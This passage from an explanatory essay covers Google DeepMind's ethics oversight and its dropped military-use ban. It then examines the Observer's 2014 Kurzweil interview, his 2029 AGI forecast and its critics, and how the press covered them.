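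DeepMind also had its own Institutional Review Committee. Schuett credits it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. An internal committee can do such useful work, but it is less well placed to overrule the people who employ its members.

### The ban on military use

The military ban was simpler than the board because Google could keep it without appointing anyone. In 2018, after employees protested its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google made its own public pledge not to build AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that accompanied the change.

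The 2018 pledge was a company policy, which Google was free to change. DeepMind's ban was reportedly a term of the sale, and neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban lapsed, the two sides agreed to drop it, or Google reads it narrowly. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind. After that, it would have been hard to say which work the old promise covered.

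Google has since gone further, signing a deal that gave its AI to the Pentagon with no restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay by turntrout, a researcher who resigned over the deal. Before Google signed, more than 250 Google DeepMind employees petitioned Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, to resist. The researcher also drafted 25 pages of alternative contract terms, including a review body that Dean would lead. Dean did not take up the proposal. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and nothing came of it.

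The essay gives one side of a dispute, from someone who lost it, and the researcher's judgement that Dean could have stopped the deal is a guess. But it describes in detail what was missing. If the 2014 board had been working, it would have been an obvious place to send those 25 pages.

Hassabis now seems to favour oversight of the whole industry. In a post discussed in the LessWrong commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he appears to ask for a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google could not close such a body on its own. The commentary calls the idea much better than nothing, but warns that the companies could capture their own regulator and argues that AI would also need an equivalent of the Commission. The scheme would be at least partly voluntary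 and would apply only to models that a company intends to release, so a laboratory could use a more dangerous one internally without any review.

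## What did the Observer's feature on Ray Kurzweil say, and what followed it?

About four weeks after Gibbs's report, the Observer published Carole Cadwalladr's feature "Are the robots about to rise?". She had interviewed Ray Kurzweil, who had joined Google 14 months earlier. Two technology sites, a British weekly and the New York Times repeated parts of the interview over the next few months. Those parts cover his job, his criticism of a rival machine and his forecast for 2029, but they don't show whether Cadwalladr mentioned DeepMind's ethics board. Both technology sites mistakenly credited the interview to the Guardian.

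### A computer that reads

Kurzweil's one-line brief was to help bring natural language understanding to Google. Natural language is ordinary speech and writing, as opposed to computer code. *Kurzweil*, a notice on the supercomputing news site insideHPC, quotes his account of how he got the job. He had been talking to Larry Page about AI, and Page told him to "do it here", with the independence of his own company but "Google-scale resources".

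The resources included data from a billion people using Google every day and the knowledge graph, a database of 800 million concepts and the relationships between them. The notice calls this database "already a neural network", without making clear whether the words are Cadwalladr's or its own. The description is wrong because a knowledge graph stores facts for a program to look up, such as which city is the capital of France, and does not learn as a neural network does.

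Kurzweil wanted to improve on IBM's Watson, which had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the discussion site Slashdot, Nerval's Lobster quoted him calling Watson "a pretty weak reader on each page" that had nonetheless read 200 million pages. He said these were all from Wikipedia, but Wikipedia was only one of Watson's sources. Kurzweil wanted Google's computer to read tens of billions of pages and understand what they implied.

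Kurzweil gave the example of a sentence about John selling his red Volvo to Mary. He said Watson did not understand that this meant a change of ownership. A program that only matches words can find the sentence when somebody asks about red Volvos, but it can't work out who should now insure the car.

Today's language models answer such questions easily, largely because they were trained on enormous quantities of text, so Kurzweil was right to bet on reading at scale. By 2017 his own team had built its best-known product, the more modest Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. Kurzweil said that it had to understand the messages, but a reply such as "Sounds good" suits many emails even if the software doesn't understand them. A sceptic could therefore have criticised Smart Reply as Kurzweil had criticised Watson. One Slashdot reader doubted that understanding mattered much, since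 radiologists already found tumours with the help of software that didn't know what a tumour was.

### Why 2029?

The Week's *Get ready for Singularity*, a column by Edie Lush, described Kurzweil's forecast as computers gaining "consciousness" by 2029, which Lush took to mean making their own decisions. Making decisions is different from being conscious. Nobody thought DeepMind's Atari program was conscious, though it decided where to move the joystick.

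Kurzweil usually ties the date to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believes a machine that passes a properly run test has human-level intelligence. *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007), a Fortune profile, describes a $20,000 bet about 2029 that Kurzweil made in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the software company Lotus. O'Keefe also called this a bet about consciousness, but its written terms use the Turing test, which is far easier to judge.

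Kurzweil bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price, performance and capacity of every information technology improve exponentially. He explained how he arrived at it in a 2017 talk, transcribed as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. In 1981 he plotted how many calculations per second a dollar could buy, after inflation, from the 1890 American census to 1980. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line. His line was smooth and bent slightly upwards, with no visible effect from either world war. He extended it to 2050, and in 2017 he said that computers were exactly where he had projected. He told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that the trend had also continued as relays gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

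Kurzweil thinks people underestimate such growth because they expect things to keep moving at the same speed. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which he was using by 2007 and repeated to Thompson (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, the version of the talk that WIRED published. After seven years, he said, the project had collected 1% of the genome, and critics concluded that the whole job would take 700 years. At a constant speed it would have. But the total was doubling every year:

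1% → 2% → 4% → 8% → 16% → 32% → 64% → 128%

Seven doublings multiply 1% by 2⁷, or 128, so the total passes 100% during the seventh year.

The genome example also shows that progress can double on the easier parts of a problem and then stall on the hard ones. When the project declared success in 2003, about 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time could not piece together. Other researchers did not fill the gaps until 2022.

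It also doesn't produce the date 2029. O'Keefe reported in 2007 that Kurzweil thought humanity was near the 1% moment in its technological growth. If machine intelligence had stood at 1% of the human level that year and doubled annually, it would have reached the human level in 2014. To reach it in 2029, it would have to double about every 3.3 years. Nobody had a way to measure the percentage or its growth rate.

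### Hardware and software

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves raised the main objection in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argued that faster computers are not enough because human-level AI also needs the right software. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lists three ways to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045 because science advances irregularly and each level of the brain that researchers come to understand reveals a more complicated one beneath it. He argued that even with a perfect scan, researchers could not copy a brain without knowing how its parts behave.

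In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He also argued, as he did again in 2017, that software improves exponentially too. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* repeats a version of this argument but concedes that software takes longer to double than hardware. This concession is large, because going from 1% to 100% takes a little under seven years if progress doubles every year, but about 33 years if it doubles every five years.

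AI Impacts found both sides short of evidence. It said Allen had not shown that progress was too slow. It also noted in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that Kurzweil had not measured software progress in years, so nobody could tell whether the software would arrive in time.

Allen was right that a chart of computing power cannot show when somebody will find the right software. But he was too pessimistic about building that software from scratch. Researchers have since made enormous progress with large neural networks without understanding the brain in detail, and these networks depend on the cheap computing that Kurzweil used his chart to predict.

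### The forecast in 2026

Kurzweil says he has been consistent about 2029 while the experts have moved towards him. In 2017 he recalled their estimates like this:

| Year | Years left on Kurzweil's forecast | Experts' consensus, as he recalled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 30 | hundreds of years |
| 2006 | 23 | 50 years |
| 2017 | 13 | 20 to 30 years |

Kurzweil's memory of the first consensus varies. In *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, a BBC Science Focus interview about his 2024 book, he put it at 100 years. His own predicted date has also varied slightly. In 1989 he gave a range from the early 2020s to the late 2030s, and O'Keefe's profile gives 2027, though O'Keefe may have been rounding.

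In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil still expected AGI in about 2029. He told BBC Science Focus that the date was starting to look "conservative". TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on a podcast disagreeing with Elon Musk, who expected AGI in 2026. Kurzweil thought people would not be convinced that soon.

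The podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, writes in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* that the forecast is on track. Diamandis calls Kurzweil a mentor and had already told O'Keefe in 2007 that the singularity was "completely obvious", so his endorsement is weak evidence, and the models' progress is much better evidence. With three years left, 2029 is a reasonable guess and may even be too late. If the forecast comes true, it will vindicate Kurzweil's date more clearly than his law, because computing power could have kept growing smoothly without anybody finding software that made good use of it.

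### What the Observer had already printed

The Observer had covered these subjects before Cadwalladr did. Its technology columnist, John Naughton, had discussed the singularity in a column about Google's self-driving car, a Toyota Prius with $250,000 of sensors and computers. He excerpted the column on his blog as *Thinking about the unthinkable*. He concluded that people urgently needed to revise their assumptions about what computers could do, but not that the singularity was necessarily near.

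Naughton's conclusion was sensible, but one of his reasons was weak. He inferred that Google's cars were far safer than human drivers because they had driven about half a million miles without an accident. American drivers have a crash serious enough for a police report only once every few hundred thousand miles, so that distance was too short to show that the cars were far safer.

Naughton's column on Google's robotics drive came after the company had bought its eighth robot maker, Boston Dynamics. He described BigDog, a four-legged machine that weighed 240 pounds, carried 340 and could keep its balance on ice when kicked hard. He noted the firm's military contracts and thought readers should be concerned, though "not in the way you might first think". So the paper had covered Google's robots and Kurzweil's singularity before the DeepMind sale became public and before Cadwalladr's feature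 appeared.

### How readers took it

After reading the interview, Lush spent much of a week exploring Kurzweil's ideas and was fairly persuaded. She pointed out that people were already connecting their brains to machines. A paralysed woman had used implanted sensors to make a robot arm lift a bottle of coffee to her lips, and another implant detected and reduced epileptic seizures. These devices read only a few signals from the brain. Kurzweil had written in 2003 that by 2030 scientists would have finished reverse-engineering the whole brain and that machine intelligence would merge with it, which is vastly harder.

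Slashdot's readers were more critical. Several called Kurzweil a crank, and one suspected that Google had hired him for publicity. Another opened the feature looking for news of DeepMind and complained of finding "absolutely nothing of substance" about what the company did or what Google wanted with it. This reader was hostile, but the other accounts of the feature do not contradict the complaint.

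Much of the argument was about immortality, because Kurzweil believes that many people now alive could live forever. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him assuring an audience that anyone still alive in five years could expect to live for five hundred years. In case he dies too early himself, he plans to leave instructions for future robots to scan his frozen body. One reader thought he was inventing stories to calm his fear of death. Kapor had similarly told O'Keefe that the singularity was "driven by a religious impulse". Both may be right about Kurzweil's motives, but his predictions could still be accurate.

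One reader made a better objection. Diarrhoea killed about two million people a year, mostly children, the reader wrote, although a cheap solution of salt and sugar can treat it. A world that failed to hand out that treatment was unlikely to hand out immortality. Kurzweil usually answers, as he did in 2017, that new technologies are expensive only while they work badly and become almost free once they work well, as smartphones did. This does not answer the objection, because salt and sugar were already almost free.

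*Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, 2014), a New York Times column published that July, gave the interview its largest new audience. It quoted the passage about the red Volvo and credited the Observer. It also described Kurzweil as "running a Manhattan project" to match human intelligence by 2029, which makes his assignment on language sound much grander than it was. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Dowd that nobody could build a brain without first understanding one, an argument that has held up as badly as Allen's. He also said that translation software worked by matching phrases that human translators had written. His complaint that companies were presenting the translators' unpaid work as the machine's has held up better.

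### Did the feature change later coverage?

Dowd's New York Times column reused one quotation from the Observer feature, but this does not establish that the feature prompted her to write about AI. The first person she cited on the danger of robots was Musk, who had said in a television interview that he invested in AI companies to "keep an eye" on them. She could have written most of the column without Cadwalladr's feature.

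The same difficulty affects anything the two papers printed afterwards, because newspapers had plenty of reasons to return to the subject. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, published *Superintelligence* that summer, and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. On 9 February 2015, nearly a year after the Kurzweil interview, the Observer printed a short comment by Joanna Bryson, who later served on Google's short-lived advisory council. Bryson (2015) disliked hearing that AI was "going to take over". She said that AI makes people smarter, that it is wrong to think of it as alien, and that the real question is whether people can keep regulating themselves.

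Bryson did not mention Kurzweil, but Kurzweil said something very similar in 2017, when he told an audience that AI was not an invasion from Mars and would make people smarter. Each could have arrived at the idea independently. They disagreed, however, about control. Bryson thought people knew many ways to build safe systems, whereas Kurzweil, answering an audience question at the same 2017 talk, said that intelligence is "inherently uncontrollable" and that no piece of code could keep an AI benign. He recommended ethical guidelines and, above all, practising the values that people want future machines to have.

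The Guardian published a new interview with Kurzweil around the time of his 2024 book, and PC Gamer reported on it. By then his title at Google was "principal researcher and AI visionary". His forecast for human-level AI was still 2029.
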